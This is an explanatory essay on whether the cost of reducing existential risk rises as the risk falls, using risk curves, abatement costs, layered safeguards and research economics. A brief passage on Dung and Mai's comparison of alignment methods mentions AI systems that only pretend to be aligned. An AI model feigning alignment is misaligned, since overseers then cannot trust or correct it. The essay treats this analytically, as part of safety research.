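# Does reducing existential risk cost more as the risk falls?

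## What does it mean for the cost of reducing a risk to rise?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The most commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Money and effort can make such a catastrophe less likely. Anyone deciding how much to spend needs to know what the next reduction costs, and whether it costs more than the last one.

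An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good, shows how easily the cost of reducing a risk can be confused with the value of reducing it. In *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, Dickens (2020) argued that halving existential risk is worth more when the risk is already low, because each halving doubles the time civilisation can expect to last. Michael Wiebe replied that marginal cost presumably rises as the risk falls, so he doubted that the claim held in general.

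Dickens's claim is about value and Wiebe's is about cost, so both can be true. For example, a halving could be worth twice as much as the previous one but cost three times as much, which would make it less cost-effective. Wiebe's reply is also ambiguous, because whether the cost rises can depend on the unit of risk reduction. Dickens counted in halvings, but Wiebe did not name a unit.

### Which probability, and for how long

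Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, divides the future into periods such as centuries and assigns each one a probability of extinction, given that humanity has survived until then. This is the risk per century. The chance of surviving several centuries is the product of the chances of surviving each. Economists usually work with shorter periods and call the same quantity the hazard rate, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) do in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

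Total risk is the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. It can be far larger than the risk in any one century. A constant risk of 1% per century gives a total risk of about 63% over a hundred centuries, and approaches certainty if it continues forever. Sittler warns against confusing the two quantities. The distinction affects the cost of reducing risk, because a programme that halves this century's risk may hardly change total risk if later centuries stay dangerous.

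To interpret a price, we also need to know how long the reduction lasts. Dickens assumes that the risk stays lower in every later century. In Sittler's simplest model, the reduction affects only the first century. "Ten billion dollars to halve the risk" could mean halving it for one century or for all of them, which are very different purchases.

### Pricing by the point and pricing by the halving

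Let *x* be the amount spent and let the risk function, *r(x)*, give the risk that remains. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models extinction risk as a decreasing function of spending. The slope, *r′(x)*, is negative because risk falls as spending rises, and its size, |*r′(x)*|, is the amount of risk that one more dollar removes. The marginal cost of reducing risk is the reciprocal, 1/|*r′(x)*|. If another $1 billion would remove a fifth of a percentage point, the marginal cost is $5 billion per point, or $50 million for a hundredth of a point.

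In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) derive the same marginal cost by inverting the function. The inverted function gives the effort needed to reach each level of remaining risk, and they calculate the marginal cost from its slope.

The marginal cost of reducing a risk rises when each further dollar removes less risk than the one before (diminishing returns), and falls when each further dollar removes more (increasing returns). Many models assume that marginal cost rises. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong 2026), for instance, assumes that the marginal cost of lowering the probability of a loss strictly increases, and that the lowest attainable probability is above zero. Such models are useful for working out what follows from rising costs, but they are not evidence that costs rise.

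Percentage points are an awkward unit for measuring reductions in a risk that is already low. Sittler, who credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea, expects each point to become much harder to remove as the risk gets low, and suggests that a given effort might instead remove a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. If so, the natural measure is the cost of halving the risk.

Suppose that the risk per century is 16% and that every halving costs $10 billion. The first halving brings the risk down to 8%, at a cost of $1.25 billion per percentage point. Each point then costs $2.5 billion between 8% and 4%, $5 billion between 4% and 2%, and $10 billion between 2% and 1%. The cost per point doubles with each halving, even though every halving costs the same.

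Those prices are averages over each step. The marginal cost at a given level of risk is *h*/(*r* ln 2), where *h* is the cost of each halving and *r* is the risk in percent. It is about $0.9 billion per percentage point at 16%, $1.8 billion at 8% and $14.4 billion at 1%.

So Wiebe's presumption holds for percentage points even if halving the risk never gets more expensive. The objection to Dickens is stronger if the cost per halving rises too, as another commenter, posting as Alex HT, suggested. Alex HT thought it seemed reasonable that risk could be reduced in proportion to its current level when it was 1–10%, but that halving it might become very difficult between 0.01% and 1%. Dickens agreed that this was more likely, but noted that Sittler and Yew-Kwang Ng had both assumed constant difficulty. Neither side cited any evidence about costs.

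Halving a hazard rate reduces the probability of catastrophe by less than half. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that faces a 75% chance of catastrophe over a period of rapid development, which corresponds to an accumulated hazard of log 4. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50%, whereas halving the probability would give 37.5%. The difference is small when the probability starts at 16% (halving the hazard gives 8.3% rather than 8%), and at 2% it hardly matters.

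Jones also uses the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, which is the percentage by which the remaining risk falls when spending goes up by 1%. This elasticity can rise even as each percentage point of risk becomes more expensive to remove. In the $10 billion example, it rises from about 0.7 after the first halving to 2.8 after the fourth. But by then 1% of the budget is a larger sum and the remaining risk is smaller, so each point costs eight times as much to remove as it did after the first halving.

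### Returns to money and returns to scale

Economists use a separate concept, "returns to scale", to describe how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. The forum post *Existential risk* applies it to risk reduction, with labour and capital as the inputs. In its example, doubling both inputs doubles the output of safety work, which is constant returns to scale. The risk then depends on that output through the normal distribution, or bell curve.

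In this example, returns to scale are constant, but returns to money, measured in risk removed, diminish. At the starting inputs the risk is 31%. Doubling labour alone lowers it only to 24%, because the extra workers have no extra equipment. Doubling both inputs lowers it to 16%. If input prices stay fixed, a growing budget can buy labour and capital in fixed proportion, so output grows in proportion to money. Yet equal additions to the budget, starting from nothing, lower the risk from 50% to 31%, then to 16%, then to 7%, with each addition removing fewer percentage points than the one before.

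### The shapes a risk function can take

How steeply the cost rises depends on the shape of the curve. In the table, *r₀* is the risk with no spending; *k*, *a* and *b* are positive constants; *h* is the cost per halving; and *f* is a risk floor, the part of a risk that no amount of the kind of spending considered can remove.

| Shape | Remaining risk *r(x)* | Marginal cost near zero risk | Cost per halving |
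|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *r₀* − *kx* | Constant, all the way to zero | Falls by half each time |
| Constant cost per halving | *r₀* · 2^(−*x*/*h*) | Doubles with every halving, without limit | Constant |
| Power law | *r₀* / (1 + *ax*)^*b* | Rises faster still; quadruples with every halving if *b* = 1 | Rises |
| Curve with a floor | *f* + (*r₀* − *f*) · 2^(−*x*/*h*) | Grows without limit at *f*, so the risk never gets near zero | Rises; no halving is possible from 2*f* or below |
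| S-shaped curve | Flat, then steep, then flat | Rises without limit, after falling at first | Falls at first, then depends on the tail |

On a straight line at $1.25 billion per point, $20 billion would end a 16% risk altogether. The other curves never quite reach zero.

Some of the most explicit work on curves of this kind is in cybersecurity, where firms spend money to lower the probability of a breach. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, review the standard model, which Gordon and Loeb introduced in 2002. The model has two classes of risk function. One is a power law, and in the other each halving of the probability costs the same amount. Both meet the model's requirement that each extra dollar lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before it.

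The choice between the two curves matters a great deal at low risk. If the first step, from 16% to 8%, again costs $10 billion, then under a power law with *b* = 1 the next three halvings cost $20 billion, $40 billion and $80 billion. The cost per percentage point rises from $1.25 billion to $5 billion, $20 billion and then $80 billion, so the last point, from 2% to 1%, costs eight times what it did under constant cost per halving. The total cost of the first step is the same on both curves, so it can't show which one applies.

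Ebel and Mitra measure this difference with an index, γ. Where γ is constant, each halving of the risk multiplies marginal cost by 2^(1+γ) and the cost per halving by 2^γ. A curve with constant cost per halving has γ = 0, and a power law has γ = 1/*b*. Their model requires γ to be zero or more, so it assumes that each halving costs at least as much as the one before.

An S-shaped curve can break that assumption. Extending the normal curve from the forum post to risks above 50% produces an S, with spending most effective when the risk is near 50%. As the risk falls from there, the cost per percentage point rises steeply while the cost per halving falls. The marginal cost of a point is about fifteen times as high at 1% as at 50%, but going from 1% to 0.5% takes well under half the money that going from 50% to 25% does. The post uses the normal distribution as an illustration, and there is no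 particular reason to think existential risk follows it.

Jones's function has a floor below which spending cannot reduce the risk. In the baseline, the risk with no spending is 1%, and only half of it is removable. Spending a year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, bringing the risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would bring it to 0.625%. No finite sum would bring it to 0.5%, so on these numbers the risk cannot be halved even once.

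### Moving along a curve and shifting it

A risk function shows how risk varies with spending when everything else is held fixed. Extra spending moves the world along this curve. A new technology or danger can change the curve itself, which changes the risk even if spending stays the same.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, which moves society along the curve, while more advanced technology shifts the curve by raising the hazard rate for any share given up. Technology can also shift the curve the other way. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) argues that a technology such as big-data analytics could cause a break in the breach function, so that a firm needs to spend considerably less on protection.

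Gan's model contains shifts in both directions. The hazard grows as AI systems become more capable, and safety knowledge scales it down. Adding log 2 to the stock of safety knowledge halves the hazard at every later time. At the laboratory's initial level of safety research, a halving takes about eight months. Doubling the share of computing power that goes to safety shortens this only to between six and seven months, partly because the returns to that computing power diminish and partly because half of the initial learning needs no dedicated computing power. That half lowers the hazard as time passes, however much computing power the laboratory gives to safety.

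Shifts in the cost curve make it hard to infer the curve from historical data. In the earlier example, halving the risk costs $10 billion, so reducing it from 8% to 4% costs $2.5 billion per percentage point. If an invention then cuts the cost per halving to $5 billion, reducing the risk from 4% to 2% also costs $2.5 billion per point. An observer who plotted spending against risk would see a flat marginal cost and might conclude that returns do not diminish, even though the marginal cost doubles with every halving on both the old curve and the new one.

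## Why would the next reduction cost more than the last?

People who expect the cost to rise usually argue from how risk reduction works, because records of past spending alone don't show how the cost changes as risk falls. The simplest argument is that sensible people take the cheapest measures first and leave the expensive ones for later.

### Cheapest measures first

Pollution economists chart this idea as the marginal abatement cost curve. In the World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023), Stéphane Hallegatte, a climate adviser at the bank, explains abatement cost with the example of a household that replaces a gas boiler with a heat pump. The household pays for the pump and the electricity to run it, but stops paying for gas. The abatement cost is the net extra cost divided by the tonnes of greenhouse gas avoided. It is negative if the household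 saves money overall.

Analysts calculate the cost per tonne of emissions avoided for every measure they can find, then rank the measures from lowest to highest, as the National Research Council's *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) describes. If measure *i* costs *cᵢ* and avoids *Aᵢ* tonnes, its cost per tonne is *cᵢ*/*Aᵢ*. A planner who follows the ranking always takes the remaining measure with the lowest cost per tonne, so the marginal cost can stay level or rise but never fall.

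The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030, according to *Costs of technology to reduce emissions*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. Measures costing less than $20 a tonne make up more than half of that potential. So the world could cut emissions by more than a quarter of their 2019 level for under $20 a tonne, but getting to half could involve measures that cost up to $100.

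How steeply the marginal cost rises depends on how much the measures differ in cost. If every measure cost $20 a tonne, the marginal cost would stay at $20 until the measures ran out.

The argument also holds only if people know what each measure costs and take the cheapest first. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, compares efficiency improvements in buildings, at $12 per tonne of carbon, with electric vehicles and public transit, at $21. A country that began with transport and then turned to buildings would see its marginal cost fall. Measures with negative costs are another reason for doubt, because none would be left if people always took the cheapest option first. Either people do not choose that way, or the estimates leave out some costs. Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, point out that the curves also omit the side benefits of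 cutting emissions and treat uncertainty only in a limited way.

A planner can have good reasons to ignore the ranking. The notes to the IPCC's *Figure SPM.7*, a chart of measures by cost, state that ranking measures by cost does not imply the order in which to carry them out. In the World Bank interview, Hallegatte argues that the ranking works for cutting emissions by 10% but misleads when the target is close to zero. Making petrol cars more efficient is cheap per tonne, but a petrol car always emits some carbon dioxide, so a country aiming for zero emissions will have to replace the cars anyway. Replacing every vehicle in ten years also costs more than doing it over thirty, so it can make sense to start early on a measure with a high cost per tonne.

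Nobody has a nearly as detailed list of measures for existential risk. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (AI Impacts, 2016) makes a rough attempt, estimating the annual cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. The estimates are $1.1–11.4 billion for geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming), $58 billion for finding and deflecting asteroids, and $1.3–3.5 trillion for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. AI Impacts considers these figures too approximate to show which measure is the most cost-effective, so a planner could not confidently use them to start with the cheapest.

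The two climate measures also show why the reductions in such a list cannot simply be added together. AI Impacts starts from a 0.01% risk of extinction from climate change and assumes that either measure would remove 88% of it. If geoengineering did so first, 0.0012% would remain. If cutting emissions then removed 88% of that, it would cost roughly $11–29 trillion a year for each hundredth of a percentage point, more than eight times the price without geoengineering.

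### Safeguards in layers

That eightfold rise would happen even if both measures cost the same. When several measures protect against the same danger, a later one can stop only what the earlier ones let through. Safety researchers compare such measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* without any safeguards, and that each safeguard fails with probability *b*, independently of the others. A catastrophe then requires all *n* safeguards to fail, so the remaining risk is

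*r* = *p* · *bⁿ*

Suppose the risk starts at *p* = 10% and each safeguard multiplies it by *b* = 0.1. The first safeguard lowers the risk to 1%, the second to 0.1% and the third to 0.01%, so they remove 9, 0.9 and 0.09 percentage points. If each costs $10 billion, the cost per percentage point rises from $1.1 billion to $11 billion and then to $111 billion, even though each safeguard removes 90% of the remaining risk.

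In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use the same arithmetic to explain why engineers layer safeguards. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves 1% of the danger, while ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave one ten-billionth of it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop a version for a whole economy in an appendix on safety in redundancy. They chose the hazard function in their main model for clarity, and the appendix looks for one with a better foundation. Each unit of consumption goods carries a risk *p* of catastrophe per period. Society can also produce safety goods, and each unit of safety goods per unit of consumption acts as one safeguard that fails with probability *b*. With *H* units of safety goods and *C* units of consumption, each unit of consumption has *H*/*C* safeguards and causes a catastrophe with probability *p*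 · *b*^(*H*/*C*). Civilisation gets through the period only if none of the *C* units causes one, so the risk for the period is

1 − (1 − *p* · *b*^(*H*/*C*))^*C*

When the risk is small, this is close to *C* · *p* · *b*^(*H*/*C*). A society that doubles its consumption therefore needs twice as many safety goods to keep the same number of safeguards on each unit.

In this model, producing more safety goods also means consuming less. Suppose total output is 100 and *b* = 0.1. One safeguard per unit of consumption leaves 50 for consumption and 50 for safety. This divides the risk by 20, because the safeguards divide it by ten and there is half as much consumption to cause a catastrophe. Two safeguards per unit leave 33 for consumption and divide the risk by a further 15, and three leave 25 and divide it by a further 13. Society gives up 50 units of consumption at the first step, then 17, then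 8. But the amount of risk removed falls faster, so removing a given amount of risk takes about seven times as much consumption at each step as at the one before.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also work out what a planner would do if technology kept improving. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by *g*(*γ* − 1) a year, where *g* is the growth rate of technology and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the values from their main simulation (*g* = 2% and *γ* = 1.5), it falls by 1% a year, compared with 0.4% in the main model.

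These results all depend on the safeguards failing independently. Dung and Mai point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time and always fail together leave 10% of the danger, the same as one safeguard would.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose that, with probability *q*, a common cause such as a shared design error defeats every safeguard at once, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The remaining risk is

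*r* = *p* · [*q* + (1 − *q*) · *bⁿ*]

However many safeguards there are, the risk cannot fall below *pq*. With *p* = 10% and *q* = 2%, the floor is 0.2%.

| Number of safeguards | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a 2% chance of joint failure | Points removed by the latest safeguard, with joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 1 | 1% | 1.18% | 8.82 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.298% | 0.882 |
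| 3 | 0.01% | 0.210% | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.201% | 0.009 |

The price per point at each step is almost the same with or without the common cause, since each safeguard removes 98% as many points as it would if failures were independent. A planner who looked only at that price would not notice the floor. But after three safeguards, the risk is 21 times as high as it would be if failures were independent.

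At that stage, adding a fourth safeguard removes less than 0.01 points. Lowering the chance of joint failure from 2% to 1% removes about 0.1 points, eleven times as much. Dung and Mai therefore think research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions from existing ones, even over techniques that fail less often.

They compare seven methods of aligning AI systems (roughly, getting them to act safely and as people intend) with seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the methods are easy to add to current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Five of the seven conditions, including extreme or sudden gains in capability and AI systems that only pretend to be aligned, could defeat all three. The comparison rests on argument rather than measured failures, and a method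 can still work under a condition that threatens it. So the comparison gives some reason to think *q* is above zero for these methods, but no estimate of how large it is.

Uncertainty about the quality of the safeguards has a similar effect, even if their failures have no common cause. Suppose the initial risk is 10%, and a planner thinks it equally likely that every safeguard fails 10% of the time or that every one fails 50% of the time. The expected risk falls to 3% with one safeguard, 1.3% with two, and 0.63% with three. The first safeguard divides the risk by 3.3, but the third divides it by only 2.1, because the possibility that the safeguards are poor accounts for a growing share of the remaining risk.

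### Research on problems of unknown difficulty

A planner can only buy another safeguard if somebody knows how to build it. Finding out how may take research, and researchers often cannot predict its cost even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to reason about problems whose cost is this uncertain in a series of essays for the University of Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute.

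He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, *D*. Spending *D* in total solves it completely, and spending any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D*, but suppose that it lies between *x* and *y* and that every order of magnitude in between is equally likely. The chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is then the share of the range covered so far, measured on a logarithmic scale:

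*P*(*z*) = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

The slope of this function is the chance that one more dollar brings success, seen from before the work starts:

*P′*(*z*) = 1 / (*z* · ln(*y*/*x*))

If the range runs from $1 million to $10 billion, it covers four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold rise in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds 7.5. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million costs $360,000 per point, while raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion costs $360 million per point. The marginal cost rises in proportion to total spending.

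The cost of a complete solution is therefore a bad guide to the cost of getting started, as AI Impacts acknowledges about its own estimates. In this example, a complete solution could cost up to $10 billion, or $100 million per point, which is almost 280 times the cost per point as spending rises from $1 million to $10 million.

Cotton-Barratt uses the even spread to represent ignorance. Roughly, he says we don't know a problem's order of magnitude if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing *D*. In the example, that chance is 25%. He expects a person's actual beliefs to form a smooth curve with a single hump. In the case he draws, the flat line is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

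Someone with no idea of the scale of a problem's difficulty would not set an upper limit on it. Cotton-Barratt shows that the chance of success from the next dollar, after *z* dollars of failed work, is then *α*/*z*, where *α* is a constant that depends on how likely very high difficulties are. The difficulty in this case follows a Pareto distribution, and each dollar has a lower chance of success than the last.

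If the problem is certain to be solved by the time *y* dollars have been spent, the chance of success per additional dollar, after *z* dollars of failed work, is 1/(*z* · ln(*y*/*z*)). This chance falls until *z* reaches about 37% of *y*, and then rises. For example, a problem that is certain to be solved by $10 billion, but is still unsolved after $9 billion, must be solved within the next $1 billion. This late rise in returns depends on assuming a firm upper limit, which is hard to justify for most research.

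The even spread can also be wrong at the lower end. Cotton-Barratt gives the case of a task that combines a research problem with a large amount of predictable work. For example, a worldwide vaccination campaign cannot succeed on $2 million, however lucky the researchers are, because making and delivering billions of doses costs far more. The second million therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of success, and later money adds much more. In other cases, a slow method has a known price, so the chance of success jumps when spending reaches it. Researchers can also sometimes tell that they are nowhere near a solution. Nobody expects the next $100 to deliver fusion power, for example. And some problems may have no solution, in which case the chance of success levels off below 100%.

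The reasoning so far applies to a single problem that no one has worked on yet. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt considers how a research field's output grows as people solve its many problems. If the difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, then solving them from easiest to hardest again gives roughly logarithmic returns.

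He also considers researchers who don't know how hard each problem is and divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. They still solve the easiest problem first, because it needs the least work. So costs can rise in research without the well-informed planner that the abatement curve requires. In his example of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, the return on further work after 1,000 units of effort is about a quarter of what it was after 200. The logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. The rule is less accurate towards the end of the field, where it predicts that the return will halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but the return falls only by a factor of 1.4.

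Some evidence suggests that real fields behave like this. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while resources grow exponentially, and inferred that returns are logarithmic. Drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although it's unclear how much of that is because companies had already found the easiest drugs. Neither case measures how far research lowers a risk.

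Returns may also diminish more slowly in a young field. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in new ones. Under a square-root rule, quadrupling the resources doubles the output, so the marginal cost rises with the square root of spending rather than in proportion to it. If research on existential risk is still a new field, its costs may be rising more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies.

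### Floors and rising sacrifice

Spending can't reduce risk below a certain floor if a problem has no solution or if a single cause could defeat every safeguard. Natural catastrophes also set a floor if all the spending goes on dangers that people create. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival rate of mammal species. This floor is therefore low, at most about 0.01% per century.

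Human error and faulty equipment may matter more. Dung and Mai note that every safety technique relies on people, who can make mistakes when writing code, and on devices that can malfunction, so no technique can become arbitrarily reliable.

Safeguards can also create new risks. AI Impacts gives the example of geoengineering that goes ahead with poor governance or before anyone fully understands its effects. In the example of independent safeguards, suppose each one adds 0.01 percentage points of new risk. The third safeguard lowers the total from 0.12% to 0.04%. The fourth removes 0.009 points and adds 0.01, so it raises the total slightly.

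Where one kind of effort reaches a floor, another may reduce the risk further. An AI laboratory can make its own systems safer, but more spending on them won't stop a rival from releasing a dangerous one, whereas an agreement between governments might. The share of risk that Jones treats as impossible to remove, which is half in his baseline, therefore depends on which kinds of effort he has in mind.

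When a risk comes from something people value, lowering it can mean giving up some of that thing, and this loss, rather than money, is often the main cost. Dung and Mai call this a "safety tax", and in AI it usually takes the form of lower performance. Limiting AI to the systems of 2010 would prevent catastrophic harm, but they don't consider this viable, because many developers would refuse to give up that much performance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise count a ban on a risky technology as a cost of safety, since society gives up the consumption the technology would have made possible.

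Each further reduction requires a larger sacrifice if people start by giving up the things they value least. A government worried about engineered pathogens might begin by banning a handful of dangerous experiments, which few people would miss. To lower the risk further, it might have to close down useful areas of biology or monitor what people do in their own homes.

This is the same reasoning as in the abatement curve, and it also depends on the order in which people choose measures. AI Impacts points out that nuclear disarmament both lowers a risk and saves money. Governments have kept their weapons anyway, presumably because they think disarming would make them less secure. Disarmament would come near the start if measures were ranked by money alone, but it might come near the end if they were ranked by what governments believe they would lose.

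Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that the sacrifice may rise most when developers try to reduce risk below the level that shared failures leave. The three methods that share five failure conditions require little sacrifice, and learning from human feedback even has commercial value because it makes models more helpful. Two other methods avoid most of these conditions but have a high safety tax. Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals, would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification requires people to break every task into smaller ones.

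The cost may rise less steeply than this. Dung and Mai also conclude that two methods with a moderate safety tax would together avoid almost all of the failure conditions, if developers can combine them. The methods are debate between AI systems in front of a human judge and direct adjustment of a model's internal representations.

### What happens to the cost of halving

Any of these mechanisms can make each percentage point of risk reduction cost more than the last, but they affect the cost of halving the risk differently.

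The cost of halving the risk stays constant if safeguards are independent and equal in price and quality. If each one costs *c* and fails with probability *b*, a halving costs *c* · ln 2 / ln(1/*b*), or about 0.3*c* when *b* = 0.1, whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%. Later halvings cost more if a common cause can make all the safeguards fail together. If the chance of that is 2% and *b* is still 0.1, the first safeguard cuts the risk to less than an eighth of its original level. The third cuts the remaining risk by less than a third, and adding more can never halve it again. Doubt about the quality of the safeguards also makes later halvings more expensive, though it does not set a floor on the risk.

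If each measure removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, taking the cheapest measures first makes each halving cost more than the last. Suppose three measures each halve the risk and cost $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion. If the risk starts at 16% and the cheapest measure is taken first, the cost per percentage point rises from about $0.6 billion to $2.5 billion and then to $10 billion. In the opposite order, each halving costs less than the last, and every percentage point costs $2.5 billion. If each measure instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, taking the cheapest first doesn't guarantee that each halving costs more. Each halving removes half as many points as the one before, so it costs more only if the average cost per point more than doubles.

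When the difficulty of research is unknown, each halving of the risk also costs more than the last, at least at first. Suppose that solving a problem would eliminate a 10% risk, and that its difficulty is again somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion. Reducing the expected risk to 5% costs $100 million, reducing it to 2.5% costs another $900 million, and reducing it to 1.25% costs another $2.2 billion. The cost per halving starts to fall after the fourth halving, but only because success is certain in the model by $10 billion. Without an upper limit, the cost per halving keeps rising, and when *α* = 1 it doubles each time, as on the power-law curve.

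Any floor on the risk, such as one set by a common cause, eventually makes further halvings impossible. Where people must sacrifice more and more consumption, the loss of well-being from each halving depends on how much more they value what they have left. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's redundancy model, with output fixed at 100, each halving takes less consumption than the one before, but each remaining unit matters more. The parameter *γ* sets how quickly a unit's value rises as consumption shrinks. With *γ* = 1.5, the loss of well-being per halving still falls. With *γ* above 2, it eventually rises without limit.

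## Under what conditions could the next reduction cost less?

The marginal cost of reducing a risk falls when early spending achieves little on its own but makes later spending more productive. For example, a fence with a gap keeps nobody out, so most of the benefit comes from the money spent closing the gap.

Whether costs can still be falling when a risk is small depends partly on why it is small. If past spending reduced the risk, that spending probably covered the unproductive early stages of the work, but those stages may still be unfunded if the risk was small to begin with.

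### Set-up costs and S-shaped curves

Suppose a programme must spend $20 billion on research and equipment before it reduces a 16% risk at all, and each halving then costs $10 billion. Including the set-up cost, the first halving costs $30 billion, or $3.75 billion per percentage point. The second costs $2.5 billion per point and the third $5 billion. So the cost per point falls between the first halving and the second, then rises.

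The cost per point falls once, from the first halving to the second, only because setting up costs more than a halving. If setting up cost $5 billion, the first halving would cost about $1.9 billion per point, less than the second would cost per point.

The forum post that models risk with a normal curve raises the possibility of such a threshold. Capital might be useless until there is enough good research to guide it, so the money that gets research over the line would be especially valuable. But the formula in the post has no threshold of this kind. It sets the risk at Φ(−*E*), where *E* is the output of safety work and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The risk that one more unit of output removes is then the height of the bell curve at *E*:

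*φ*(*E*) = *e*^(−*E*²/2) / √(2π)

The risk reduction from an extra dollar is highest at *E* = 0, where the risk is 50%, so returns in the post's example diminish from the first dollar. Even in a version that starts above 50%, returns begin to diminish long before the risk is small.

There is nothing special about 50%, though. It is the midpoint of a curve that runs from 100% to zero. If a catastrophe has only a 1% chance of happening when nobody does anything to prevent it, the curve should run from about 1% to zero:

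*r*(*x*) = *M* · Φ(*m* − *x*/*s*)

Here *M* is the maximum risk, *s* sets the scale of spending, and *m* sets how much spending it takes to reach the steep part. The curve is steepest where the risk is *M*/2, however small *M* is. The table uses *M* = 1%, *m* = 2 and *s* = $10 billion.

| Total spending | Remaining risk | Cost per hundredth of a point, over the latest $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977% | – |
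| $10 billion | 0.841% | $0.74 billion |
| $20 billion | 0.500% | $0.29 billion |
| $30 billion | 0.159% | $0.29 billion |
| $40 billion | 0.023% | $0.74 billion |
| $50 billion | 0.001% | $4.7 billion |

The cost per hundredth of a point falls by 60% here, even though the risk is below 1% throughout. So a planner can't tell from the level of risk alone whether costs are rising or falling. A risk of 0.6% could be on the first half of a curve that started at 1%, or far down the tail of one that started at 90%.

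On this curve, each halving costs less than the one before, because the normal distribution has a thin tail. The first halving costs $20 billion, the second $6.6 billion and the third $4.7 billion. On a logistic curve, which looks much the same in the middle, the cost per halving levels off, and on an S-shaped curve with a fatter tail it eventually rises.

### Parts that are worthless alone

Suppose terrorists could obtain a dangerous pathogen by any of three routes, and the chance of catastrophe is 9% as long as at least one route is open. Closing each route costs $10 billion. Closing the first two doesn't reduce the risk, because the terrorists can still use the third. Closing the third eliminates the 9% risk, at a cost of about $1.1 billion per percentage point.

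Accidents work differently, because closing one unsafe laboratory doesn't make an accident at another more likely. Three laboratories that each have an independent 3.1% chance of causing a catastrophe also create a total risk of about 9%. Closing them one by one removes 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 percentage points. The reductions grow slightly because closing one laboratory doesn't prevent a catastrophe if another would also have caused one. This effect is small when the risks are low, but if each laboratory had a 30% chance, the three closures would remove 15, 21 and 30 points.

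Many deliberate threats probably fall in between. The middle column of the next table assumes that closing a route eliminates half of its danger and shifts the other half to the routes still open.

| Percentage points removed by | Separate accidents | Half of the danger moves | All of the danger moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First closure | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second closure | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Third closure | 3.1 | 5.6 | 9 |

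When closing one route moves the danger to those still open, closing the last of the three removes the most risk, whether the total is 9% or 0.009%. The next reduction can therefore cost less even when the risk is tiny, provided that the closures work and there is no fourth route.

Economists call something that is only as good as its worst part a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his 1983 article of the same name, writes the amount available to a community as

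*X* = min *xᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the contribution of member *i*. If terrorists can work in any country, for instance, the world's protection depends on the country with the laxest rules.

Weakest links do not guarantee increasing returns, however. Raising a single contribution may do nothing, but doubling every contribution doubles *X*. Suppose each $10 billion spent on one of the three routes halves the chance of a catastrophe by that route, and terrorists always choose the easiest route. A planner who improves all three together pays $30 billion for every halving, and the cost per percentage point doubles each time, as it would with a single route. Returns increase in the earlier example because each route is either open or closed, so a planner cannot close all three gradually.

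In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Kremer considers production processes made up of many tasks. The theory is named after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, a product has its full value only if every task succeeds, and several low-skilled workers can't replace one highly skilled worker. By contrast, several poor safeguards can replace a good one when they are layered, because only one of them has to work.

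Applied to risk, this means that improving one task is worth more when the others are reliable. Suppose that a defence against a 1% risk of a catastrophic pandemic involves five tasks: detecting the outbreak, identifying the pathogen, and developing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine. If each task succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the remaining risk is

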